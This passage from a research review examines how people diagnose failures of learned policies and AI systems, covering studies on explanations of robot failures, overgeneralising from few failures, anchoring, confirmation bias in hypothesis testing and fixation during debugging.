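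Both kinds of explanation improved both answers, but knowing the reason helped people choose a remedy more than knowing the failed step did. Only the people who knew the reason found choosing a remedy easier than those without explanations did. But the reason is itself a diagnosis, so people who read that something is hiding the object have little left to work out. The experiment shows that people can use a correct diagnosis, and that videos alone often don't give them one. The robot's policy was also assumed to be sound, and the failures had causes such as an object out of reach or a malfunctioning motor.

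In a follow-up, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) added the last step the robot had completed successfully. People did best when given both this step and the reason for the failure. In a second experiment, explanations written by a neural network worked as well as the researchers' own, even for an office that was new to the network.

### Testing a suspicion against more cases

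Someone testing a theory about a failure needs to see other situations where the theory predicts failure, and a fixed set of clips may not include them. Amitai and colleagues tested whether people do better when they can request such clips. Their 13 participants had all taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, which lets users query for clips, and five browsed 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

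The researchers made each faulty driver by combining two agents. The first drove normally along a motorway until a trigger event, such as being in the second lane and below another car, and then the second agent took over. In one version the second agent preferred the top lane, and in another it tried to hit other cars.

The most realistic task began with two clips of the collision-seeking driver. Participants knew what the fault was and had to work out what triggered it, then check their answer with their tool. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first hypothesis; four of them got closer to the truth and none got further from it. Five ASQ-IT users found the exact trigger at some point, and four of them confirmed it and gave it as their final answer. Of the five people with fixed clips, three rejected the correct trigger in favour of a vaguer, partly correct one. They complained that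 they couldn't find the clips they needed.

ASQ-IT's advantage comes from how it selects clips. The user describes a situation in a query, and the tool picks up to four matching clips at random, regardless of outcome. For the delivery robot, a query for rain would return successes as well as failures. Even so, one ASQ-IT user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

The comparison had 13 participants, so it is suggestive at best. The planted fault also suited ASQ-IT, because it began at a definite moment that people could describe using the tool's menus. A fault that develops in training may depend on something the menus don't include.

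Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, in *Beyond Value* (2022), studied faults that nobody had planted. Their agent, like the one in Khanna and colleagues' study, planned its moves in a strategy game by predicting what would happen next. It won 80% to 90% of its games against other agents. Its developers wrote rules that a correct prediction could never break, then used a program to search for violations in one game the agent had lost, which contained 103,520 predicted changes from one state to the next.

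One rule was that a base can't gain health. The agent broke this rule for one enemy base in 26,540 of its predictions, about a quarter of the total. Another rule was that a type of unit called an immortal can't appear unless the player has a building that produces it. The search found 663 violations, 611 of them at the last decision before the agent lost. When the developers applied the same rule to banelings, another type of unit, they found two violations.

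A single impossible immortal would have shown only that the agent could make this mistake. The comparison between units suggested that the agent may have had too little experience of immortals in training, since it rarely used them. The developers offered this explanation as a hypothesis. The counts don't establish that the bad predictions caused the loss.

Lam and colleagues then gave the tool to seven graduate students who had studied reinforcement learning but had never seen the agent. In a two-hour session that included a half-hour tutorial, the students wrote 126 rules. Of these, 98 were sound and 12 described things that would be suspicious but not impossible. The other 16 were wrong about the game, so any violations of them would have been false alarms. The students based 30 of the usable rules on screenshots of flawed predictions, and came up with about two-thirds of the usable rules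 independently. People with some training can evidently turn individual flaws into general tests. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that they find more faults this way than by reading through the same game. The method also works only for agents whose predictions people can read, which excludes many modern systems.

### Developers reading the records of language-model agents

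Language-model agents seem well suited to studying real debugging, because developers already work from recorded runs and natural faults are plentiful. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,268 posts and code snippets about bugs in such agents from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face, and classifies the bugs by type, root cause, effect and the part of the agent involved. The collection could supply realistic faults for experiments, but it doesn't show which kinds of example help people find such faults.

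*AgentStepper* comes closer. Its twelve participants all had records of agents working on software. It compared the ordinary method, reading the raw log in whatever program the participant liked, with using an interactive debugger. The debugger shows the run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent's program and the language model and one between the program and its tools. It also summarises each message in a sentence, shows how the code changed, and lets the user pause the run or edit a prompt.

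The two groups scored almost the same on questions about what had happened in a run, 64% with raw logs and 67% with the debugger. But people with raw logs found the bug in 17% of attempts, and people with the debugger found it in 60%. The raw-log group was also more frustrated, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 2.4. If the pattern holds in a larger study, people need more than the ability to follow a failed run to find the fault in it.

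The bugs in that experiment were in the ordinary code that connects the language model to its tools, so the experiment didn't test whether a better view of the run helps when the fault lies in what the model has learned.

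## Overgeneralising from one failure or a handful

After watching a policy fail, people usually settle on a rule about when it fails, such as "the robot can't handle wet floors". These rules are often wrong, even when they come from people who have studied machine learning. The closest experiment used an image model, and about half the rules that researchers could check were false. People seem to make this mistake mainly because they assume the failures they see are typical and don't allow for how those failures were chosen. There is less evidence that dramatic failures mislead people more than dull ones.

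### Striking cases and unrepresentative ones

Much of the relevant psychology comes from experiments on how people judge a group from one of its members. In a well-known experiment, summarised on the web page *Biased sampling*, Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave people a hardship story about a woman on welfare. They told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told the rest neither. Even readers who had been told she was atypical drew conclusions about welfare recipients in general from her story.

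A similar warning on a failure example may not work either. A developer can read that the robot rarely skids, then watch a video of it skidding and conclude that it has a skidding problem.

People may overgeneralise from a few failures because they often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman described this habit in the 1970s and called it the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of names in which the women were more famous but the men slightly more numerous. Most listeners thought the list contained more women. Someone who has just watched a delivery robot hit a door may overestimate its collision rate in the same way, because ordinary deliveries are harder to recall.

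Evidence is mixed on whether vivid information influences people more than it should. *Beyond the obvious*, a paper on decision-making, describes vivid information as concrete, emotionally rich and likely to call up mental images, and reports that it carries disproportionate weight in people's judgements. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found little support for a general effect of vividness. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, report that vividness often makes no difference to people's attitudes, and that when it does, it can make them either more or less favourable. Blondé and Girandola (2016) later pooled the experiments on persuasion in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*.

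The evidence for the power of anecdotes is stronger. Freling et al. (2014) describe a substantial literature, including Taylor and Thompson's review, in which a single story influences people more than statistics from far more cases. The two findings are compatible, because an anecdote can outweigh a table of figures without being vivid. People may give the figures too little weight, or overlook that one case is a tiny sample.

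If vividness is the problem, a debugging tool could replace videos with plain logs. If people neglect how the sample was chosen, logs of the same ten failures would mislead them just as much, and the tool should show how it chose the failures and how many successes it left out. Hamill and colleagues' result suggests that people neglect the sample, since they had the information they needed and didn't use it. But all the readers got a vivid story, so a duller one might have had less effect. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing developers the same failures as videos or as logs, and by choosing those failures either at random or with a search program.

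Expertise may not offer much protection against overgeneralising. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) tested whether people notice when an experiment uses too few examples of each category. If a researcher compares reactions to men and women by using one man and one woman, any difference could come from some quirk of those two people. The study's 106 undergraduates, 72 graduate students and 48 psychology faculty members tended to miss this kind of flaw unless it was rather obvious. Comparing two policies by watching one clip of each has the same flaw.

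### Explaining a failure can hide the exceptions

People who debug a policy ask why it failed, and looking for a reason changes what they notice. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, so participants could memorise all ten. A Dax also tended to suit cold climates and a Kez hot ones. This pattern always held for some participants, but for others it was wrong for two of the ten vehicles in every round.

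Participants guessed each vehicle's type and then saw the right answer. The researchers asked some to explain aloud why the vehicle might be of that type, and others to say whatever they were thinking. Everyone went through the ten vehicles up to 15 times, stopping once they got them all right. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never got all ten right, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers learned the climate clues better and the colours worse. They were also more likely to go by the climate when judging new vehicles whose colour and climate clues pointed to different types.

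A second experiment, with 164 participants, replaced the vehicles with ten individuals who gave to charity either rarely or often. Age and personality predicted how often they gave, and in one version each pattern had two exceptions. The comparison group knew they would have to explain the behaviour later, so both groups had reason to think it had an explanation. Explaining during the task led to more errors when the patterns had exceptions, especially on the exceptions. The gap appeared by the second round and remained in the fifth, although participants saw the correct answer for each individual in every round.

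Williams and colleagues think this happens because a good explanation treats a case as an instance of something general, so someone who asks "why?" looks for a broad pattern and pays less attention to details that set one case apart. Explaining did no harm in either experiment when the pattern had no exceptions, and the same tendency can help people find such patterns. In an earlier study, *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), Williams and Lombrozo had people sort eight robots into two categories. An obvious rule fitted six of the robots, but people who explained were more likely to find a subtle rule that fitted all eight.

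People may even keep looking for a tidier rule when they already have one that works. Kon and Lombrozo, in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, showed people four imaginary creatures that ate flies and four that ate crabs. The fly-eaters' snouts all pointed up, and the crab-eaters' all pointed down. It was easier to notice that most fly-eaters lived on land and most crab-eaters in water, but that rule had two exceptions. In one version of the task, both exceptions were newborns, so "land or water, except for newborns" predicted every creature's diet.

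This rule was enough for accurate predictions, so people who wanted only those could have stopped once they found it. But people who had to explain each creature's diet reported the snout rule more often than people who wrote down their thoughts, and the newborn version didn't clearly weaken the effect. The evidence is shaky, because in Kon and Lombrozo's first experiment the difference wasn't statistically significant for the newborn version alone, and in their second the overall effect only just reached significance.

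If a policy has two faults, a single rule may not explain all its failures. Suppose a developer sees ten failures, eight because the robot can't detect water and two because it cuts corners too tightly. A developer who wants one explanation may settle on water and dismiss the other two failures as noise, or may settle on "poor steering", which seems to cover all ten. Either way, the developer is likely to miss the second fault.

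Dismissing exceptions is sometimes right. Williams and colleagues point out that when observations vary a lot, a few exceptions can lead people away from a real pattern. A robot that fails at most puddles will get past some by luck, and a developer who then abandons the theory that puddles cause the failures has overgeneralised from one success. Williams and colleagues also designed their tasks to bring out the harm of explaining, using short lists of features and patterns that were wrong a fifth of the time, so their experiments establish that explaining can cause overgeneralising but not how often it does so in debugging.

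### How often people's rules about a model are wrong

Johnson and colleagues measured how often such rules are true. Their 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course or had practical experience in artificial intelligence, machine learning or computer vision. The model detected objects in photographs, and its errors had arisen naturally. Each student looked at twelve screens of 20 photographs. All the photographs on a screen contained the same kind of object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis. The student then described a group of photographs on which the model seemed to do badly.

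Some screens showed randomly chosen errors. Others came from Domino or PlaneSpot, the tools that group similar inputs on which a model does badly. The students didn't know which method had produced each screen. Three students saw each screen, which gave 180 hypotheses in all.

A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on other matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. The researchers found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the other 44. Seventy of the 136 (51%) were correct.

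| How the photographs were chosen | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Photographs that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically reliable. The three methods ranked in the same order at every threshold the researchers tried, not just 20 points.

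The students found the screens from both tools easier to describe than the random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the photographs. But descriptions that fitted well were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the tools. Among the tools' hypotheses, the number of photographs that fitted was also almost unrelated to the size of the model's accuracy gap, with a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

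Johnson and colleagues' explanation is that a tool can collect the failures from a recognisable group and leave out the successes, as in the rain example. Every photograph on a screen could then show a train at night, even if the model does not generally fail on trains at night.

This also bears on the dispute about vividness, because some screens are unlikely to have been much more vivid than others. They all showed photographs of the same kinds of objects. The screens differed in how the photographs had been chosen, and the share of correct hypotheses ranged from 35% to 73%. Careful selection can evidently make people's rules better or worse.

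The photographs often fit several rules. All three students gave equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the 40 screens from the two tools. They gave three different hypotheses for 30%, and two of the three agreed on the rest. All three proposed "broccoli on pizza" for one PlaneSpot screen, but they gave three unrelated hypotheses for another. A developer working alone wouldn't see these alternatives and might think the pattern was obvious.

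The study's design may have made the students look worse than working developers would. They had to write a hypothesis for every screen, even if they saw no pattern, and the instructions asked for a description that matched as many photographs as possible. They also had no way to test an idea. Several wanted to see more photographs, and one wanted to search for others to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". But they had already seen 40 random photographs of each type of object and the model's overall accuracy, which is more context than some debugging tools provide.

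The 35% for random errors is hard to interpret because no one wrote hypotheses without seeing any errors. Some of the hypotheses based on random errors may have been correct only because small, distant or partly hidden objects are hard for any detector. The 44 untested hypotheses could also shift the results in either direction. Some may have described situations too rare to matter much, but the search may also have missed matching photographs.

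A wrong rule about when a model fails can lead people to spend money on the wrong fix. For example, a company that believes its model misses stop signs in snow may send cars to snowy regions to collect data. Johnson and colleagues note that this may achieve nothing if snow isn't the problem, and may even make the model worse on other photographs.

### Judging a language model from one answer

People also overgeneralise when they work with language models. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people who weren't AI experts try to improve a chatbot by rewriting its prompt, the written instructions the model receives. The participants changed the prompt as ideas occurred to them and did little systematic testing. They tended to treat a problem as solved once a change worked in one conversation, and to conclude from a single failure that the chatbot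 couldn't follow that kind of instruction.

They also expected the chatbot to take instructions as a person would. A person who follows an instruction correctly once has usually understood it, but a language model may respond differently to a slightly different request, or even to the same request a second time, so one success is weaker evidence about a model. The study was small and observational, so it can't show how common this habit is or how much harm it does. Current models also follow instructions more reliably than those of 2023, so a single success may now be stronger evidence.

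Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference on a much larger scale. They asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, in subjects including law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

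In a pilot survey, most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy is unlikely to affect what people expect in arithmetic. To find informative pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates, and used its predictions to choose more pairs. They eventually collected 18,972 examples. BERT could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's estimates, which suggests that people generalise in consistent ways.

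Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a person would change their estimate after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a correct one. In one example, people doubt that a model can answer a hard chemistry question if it gets a basic question about colour wrong, but a correct answer about colour does little to convince them that it can.

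A person who can't answer an easy question will usually fail harder ones too. This is a less reliable guide to language models, because the questions that are hard for them aren't always the ones that are hard for people. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly solved a problem about disposable income but got a simple arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of one player's position in a question about a football team, then failed a nearly identical question about another player. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

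Beliefs like these can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. One can do only arithmetic, and people use it only for that. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Someone who sees the second model succeed at arithmetic might trust it with all three. If they ask equal numbers of each kind of question, it will be right two-thirds of the time, while the simpler model is always right on the questions it gets.

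To find out whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is a person's estimate of the chance that it will be correct, the score before scaling is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

High confidence in a correct answer raises the score, and so does doubt about a wrong one. The number $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers matter. It is 1 for someone who would use a model when it is more likely than not to be right, and 99 for someone who has to be 99% sure. The researchers then averaged the scores over many questions and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1.

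With equal weights, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models, at 0.569. At the 99% level, it had the lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident when mistakes have serious consequences.

The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is too small to support much of a ranking. It comes from 500 pairs of questions and uses BERT's predictions in place of people's actual beliefs. It matters more that all eight models did badly at this level. Because wrong answers carry so much weight here, the score is close to the average probability of failure that people would assign to the questions a model got wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 therefore means that people would still have given the model about a 60% chance of success on those questions.

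Newer models answer far more of these test questions correctly, so the ranking is out of date. People's expectations may have changed too, as Vafa and colleagues predicted they might once people understood language models better. Participants in their survey also saw only one answer at a time, whereas a developer may see dozens. The general risk will remain as long as models fail on questions that people find easy, or fail on one question and succeed on another that looks the same.

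### When one failure is enough

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) lists generalising from a few examples among the things people do better than statistical learning systems. People can learn from so little because they already know a great deal about how objects move and how others behave, and because they look for causes. The paper also lists overgeneralising as a weakness that people and machines share, and gives stereotyping as a human example.

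A calculation shows how much one failure can tell a developer. Suppose she thinks that there is a 10% chance that the robot fails at every puddle and a 90% chance that it fails at only 2% of them. She sends it towards a puddle and it fails. The chance that it fails at every puddle is now

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.85$$

One failure has raised her estimate from 10% to 85%. Waiting for another twenty would waste time and might damage the robot.

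But the calculation assumes that she chose the puddle before she knew what would happen. Suppose instead that the robot has met 100 puddles, and a tool shows her one failure but not the results of the other 99 runs. Even if the robot fails at only 2% of puddles, there is an 87% chance that the tool has at least one failure to show her. Replacing 0.02 with 0.87 in the formula gives about 11%, so the recording should hardly change her mind.

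People can also generalise too little. A developer who concludes only that the robot fails at the puddle by the main entrance may patch that one spot and leave the fault in place. Vafa and colleagues found that for most pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. Some of those people may have generalised too little, since a wrong answer to any question is at least weak evidence that a model is less capable overall. Williams and colleagues suggest that leaning towards overgeneralisation can do more good than harm in some settings, such as mathematics and science lessons. If a robot might injure someone, it may be reasonable to assume that a failure will also occur in other situations until tests show otherwise.

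Cognitive scientists have a simple model of how far people generalise. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed that people extend what they know about one situation to another less and less as the two become less alike, and that the decline is roughly exponential:

$$g(d) = e^{-\lambda d}$$

Here $d$ is how different the new situation seems, $g$ is how strongly a person expects the same result, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly that expectation fades as $d$ grows. Suppose a fault causes failures in every situation up to a distance of 2 and in none beyond it. A person with a $\lambda$ of 0.2 still has an expectation of 45% at a distance of 4, where the policy is safe, and so overgeneralises. A person with a $\lambda$ of 1.5 has an expectation of only 22% at a distance of 1, where the policy always fails, and so undergeneralises.

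Some evidence suggests that people judge AI systems this way. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, asked people to guess which of two labels an image classifier had given to a photograph. Some also saw a map of the parts that had most influenced the classifier. Other participants marked the parts they thought were important for each label. The researchers proposed that people compare the classifier's map with the one they would have drawn, and that support for a label falls exponentially as the two maps become less alike. The theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's answers. A version in which support didn't steadily fall as the maps diverged predicted the answers less well.

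The theory also holds that people start by expecting an AI system to make the same decisions as they would. If that is true of learned policies too, people will judge the distance between two situations by what matters to them, and the policy may respond to something else. Suppose the robot stops in front of a puddle and won't move on. The real fault is that it mistakes bright reflections for holes in the floor, but the developer thinks that the problem is water. With a $\lambda$ of 1 and some invented distances, her expectations look like this:

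| New situation | Distance as she sees it | Failure rate she expects | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another puddle | 0.2 | 82% | 100% |
| A soaked doormat that doesn't shine | 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Dry, polished tiles | 3 | 5% | 100% |

Her belief about water makes her overgeneralise to the doormat and undergeneralise to the tiles. Being more cautious won't help, because a higher $\lambda$ would improve her estimate for the doormat but worsen the one for the tiles. She needs to learn that reflections matter and water doesn't. She could learn this from a single run across the dry tiles, but not from more recordings of puddles, because puddles are both wet and shiny.

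## Anchoring on the first bug found

A developer who has seen a delivery robot fail at a puddle might go wrong in several ways. She might think the robot is worse overall than it is. She might keep blaming water after the robot has failed on dry, polished tiles. Or she might fix the puddle problem and never notice that the robot cuts corners too tightly. People call all of these anchoring on the first bug, but they have different causes.

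Experiments on first impressions of AI systems have found small effects or none. There is better evidence that people hold on to a first explanation, partly because of the tests they choose. It is much less clear that finding one fault stops people from finding others, and no published experiment seems to have tested this with people debugging learned policies. (Anchoring can also mean leaning too heavily on an AI system's own answer, as in Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, which is a separate problem.)

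### First impressions of the whole system

The best-known evidence on first impressions comes from Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*. They built a tool for searching 30 cooking videos. Students used it to check whether kitchen staff followed nine rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. For each search, a student picked an action, an object and a location, and an image model sorted the videos into matches and non-matches.

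Four of the rules involved things the model recognised reliably, four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples, and one was an attention check. Everyone got the same rules, but of the 110 students in the analysis, 57 started with the model's strengths and 53 with its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, such as the video segments behind each answer.

Students who saw the model's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, but they later underestimated its accuracy where it was strong and were less sure of their estimates. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in their mistakes and in their accuracy estimates, and about 4% of the variation in their confidence, so it was far from the main influence. Still, the first impression seemed to last, since these students underrated the model's strengths even though they had seen those strengths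 most recently.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that students who saw the model's strengths first relied on it too much. The evidence for this is indirect. Those students reported using the explanations more, but the order had no detectable effect on how many searches students ran for each rule or how accurately they judged the model's weaknesses. The researchers suspect that many errors were too hard to spot, because finding a video the tool had wrongly left out meant looking through a long list of non-matches.

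Students who had explanations were more confident when predicting what the model would do with new images, but students were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two later experiments were closer to a debugging session, and first impressions mattered less in them. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues showed people blurred photographs, each with a box supposedly marking where an image classifier had found a face, though there was no classifier. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

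In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 images, and the classifier's box was correct in 60% of them. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The three groups made corrections of almost identical quality and gave the classifier almost identical ratings. First impressions had a clear effect only on difficult images with a wrong box. There, the final boxes of people who had started with the less accurate half overlapped the wrong ones by 19% on average, compared with 24% in each of the other groups. These people were slightly more sceptical of the classifier, but their similar ratings suggest they were unaware of it.

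The second experiment, with 354 people, tested whether an impression of a model survives an update. In the first session, the classifier placed 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes correctly, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that the model was being updated, and all three groups did an identical second session, where their agreement with the classifier was 63%, 62% and 61%. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they know that a model has changed. If developers do the same, a bad impression of a policy might not last past its next training run.

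Pesenti and colleagues argue that their task is a better guide to debugging than the cooking videos, where participants chose what to inspect and couldn't correct the model. But their task is less like debugging a policy in one respect, because each photograph contained the answer and participants could place the box without any opinion of the classifier. A developer deciding which of a robot's 1,000 episodes to watch has to rely on some general idea of where the robot is weak, so a first impression could mislead them.

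He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested whether a debugging exercise would teach people when to trust an AI system that spots fake hotel reviews. Their 234 participants judged ten reviews with the system's advice, then another ten. Between the two sets, most of them did the exercise, checking the system's advice on eight reviews and correcting the words it had highlighted as evidence. Some started with the reviews the system handled best, some with those it handled worst, and some with a random mixture.

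The order in which people saw the cases made no statistically significant difference. But people who did the exercise relied on the system less afterwards. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 34% of the time before the exercise and 28% after. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, because the system was better at the task than they were. The drop in switching was larger, from 39% to 29%, for those who saw the worst cases first.

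He and colleagues suggest that meeting the system's weaknesses early may have put people off the system. The choice of cases could also explain the result. The system got 80% of the reviews right in the main task but only half in the exercise, so even people who started with its best work saw a much higher share of failures than in the main task. Debugging sessions also overrepresent failures, usually by more.

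### Keeping the first explanation

Once someone has an explanation for a bug, they may never choose a test that challenges it. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) is the classic demonstration. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted, and they were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

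The rule was that the numbers increased. Most students first thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers going up in twos, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. Every such set also fits the true rule, so the answer was always yes. Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, and the answer was no for about a fifth of those sets. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four sets on average, and the answer was yes for almost all of those sets.

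Some students held on to a rule even after Wason had told them it was wrong. In more than half of these cases, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them first said that the middle number was the average of the other two, and later that neighbouring numbers differed by the same amount.

The developer who blames water when the real problem is reflections could make the same mistake. If she tests the robot on one puddle after another, it will keep failing, and each failure will make her more certain that water is the cause.

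It is often a bad idea for developers to test mostly situations where they expect the policy to succeed, for reasons that Klayman and Ha (1987) explain in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They use the term "positive test strategy" for testing cases where one expects to see the effect. A positive test can still prove the hypothesis wrong, so using this strategy isn't the same as avoiding contrary evidence. Wason's task was unusual in that no positive test could prove the students' first rules wrong, because those rules were usually narrower than the true one.

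Suppose that 50 of the robot's 1,000 episodes are failures. The developer's rule is that the robot fails at puddles. There are puddles in 50 episodes, and the robot fails in 30 of these. Her rule is therefore wrong in two ways: it predicts 20 failures that didn't happen and misses 20 that did. She can check it in four ways:

| What she picks | What she checks | Chance that one episode contradicts her rule |
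|---|---|---|
| An episode with a puddle | Whether the robot failed | 20 in 50, or 40% |
| An episode without a puddle | Whether the robot failed | 20 in 950, or 2.1% |
| A known failure | Whether there was a puddle | 20 in 50, or 40% |
| A known success | Whether there was a puddle | 20 in 950, or 2.1% |

Looking at puddles is 19 times as likely to expose a mistake as looking at episodes without them. The reason is that failures are rare. Let $p$ be the share of episodes that are failures, and assume that the rule predicts about the right number of them. Then the rule's false alarms and its misses are equally numerous, but the false alarms are spread over far fewer episodes. If $z^+$ is the chance that a positive test contradicts the rule, and $z^-$ is the chance that a negative test does, Klayman and Ha show that

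$$z^+ \approx \frac{1-p}{p}\, z^-$$

With a failure rate of 5%, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. A positive test is the better choice whenever $p$ is below one half and the rule is about the right size.

The two productive checks in the table find different mistakes. Running the robot at more puddles can show that the rule is too broad, if the robot gets past some of them. Reviewing known failures can show that the rule is too narrow, if some of them happened on dry floors. A developer who does only the first check can end up like Wason's students. If the robot failed at every puddle and also on polished tiles, testing more puddles would never show her that the rule was too narrow, but the failures on tiles would. She would find those by looking through a random sample of failures, but would miss them if her tool showed her only failures that looked like the first one.

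If she has only one recorded failure, she has to choose tests that could distinguish her explanation from the alternatives. Testing on dry, shiny floors would do this much faster than testing on dry floors picked at random.

Changing the labels in Wason's task helped people a great deal. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues (1980) in which each set of numbers was called a "DAX" or a "MED" instead of right or wrong. Sets that fit Wason's original rule were DAX, and all others were MED. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of both, which led more of them to the answer. By analogy, a developer could write down when the robot succeeds as well as when it fails, and test both statements. Nobody seems to have tried this with learned policies.

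People may also give too little weight to contrary evidence when they see it. Rastogi and colleagues describe this with a modified version of Bayes' rule. They developed it for people who receive advice from an AI system. Without the term for that advice, the odds a person gives to water over reflections, after seeing evidence $D$, are

$$\left(\frac{P(D \mid \text{water})}{P(D \mid \text{reflections})}\right)^{\alpha} \left(\frac{P(\text{water})}{P(\text{reflections})}\right)^{\gamma}$$

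When $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Confirmation bias corresponds to a $\gamma$ above 1, which gives extra weight to what the person already believed. Suppose the developer is 80% sure that the problem is water, odds of 4 to 1. The robot then fails on dry tiles, which is ten times as likely if the problem is reflections as if it is water. Her odds should fall to 0.4, or a 29% chance that it is water. With a $\gamma$ of 2, she starts from odds of 16 and ends at 1.6, so she still thinks water is more likely, at 62%.

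Explanations of an AI system's behaviour don't necessarily correct such beliefs. Bauer et al. (2023) found in *Explained* that explanations changed people's ideas about how the world works, but that confirmation bias affected these changes, so misconceptions could persist and even build up.

### Developers at work

All of these experiments used artificial tasks. Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale from the Trenches*, watched ten developers at a software startup think aloud while doing their ordinary work, for up to an hour each. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file or running code. They marked those that seemed to involve a cognitive bias, and those that the developer later had to undo, redo or throw away.

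| | Actions | Later reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a bias | 953 | 759 | 80% |
| Without a bias | 1,131 | 345 | 31% |
| With fixation (one group of biases) | 477 | 428 | 90% |

Fixation, the most common group, covered sticking to an initial assumption despite new or contradictory information. When one developer's database query returned nothing, he decided that his syntax was wrong. He tried five versions without noticing that his programming environment had stopped working. After restarting it, he had to try all five again. Because of this one assumption, he reversed 91 actions that had taken him almost 12 minutes.

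These numbers probably overstate the harm. The researchers judged which actions were biased from recordings of whole sessions, and a developer who sticks to a hunch looks much more fixated when the hunch turns out to be wrong than when it leads to a fix. Undoing things is also a normal part of debugging, as the 31% for unbiased actions shows. The actions aren't independent either, since a single wrong idea accounted for more than a fifth of all the reversals linked to fixation.

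The study does show what fixation looks like in practice, and that it can waste a lot of time. Developers may also find it hard to notice in themselves. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked 16 developers how often various biases occur, the developers rated those involving memory, convenience and preconceptions as the most frequent, not fixation.

The developers were working on conventional software, where an error message or a failing test eventually showed them that they were wrong. Someone debugging a learned policy may wait much longer for that signal. If they retrain the robot with more puddles and it then crosses them safely, its success will seem to confirm that water was the problem, even if the robot learned about reflections from the new data.

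### Missing the second fault

Radiologists have worried since the 1960s that finding one abnormality on an X-ray makes them miss others. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that a radiologist who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. Many psychologists now prefer the term "subsequent search misses", which describes the error without assuming a cause.

The standard experiment uses two versions of an X-ray that shows a real abnormality. In one version, researchers add a second abnormality, usually a simulated lung nodule. Radiologists read both versions, some time apart. If they find the original abnormality less often when the nodule is present, the nodule must be responsible, because nothing else in the image has changed.

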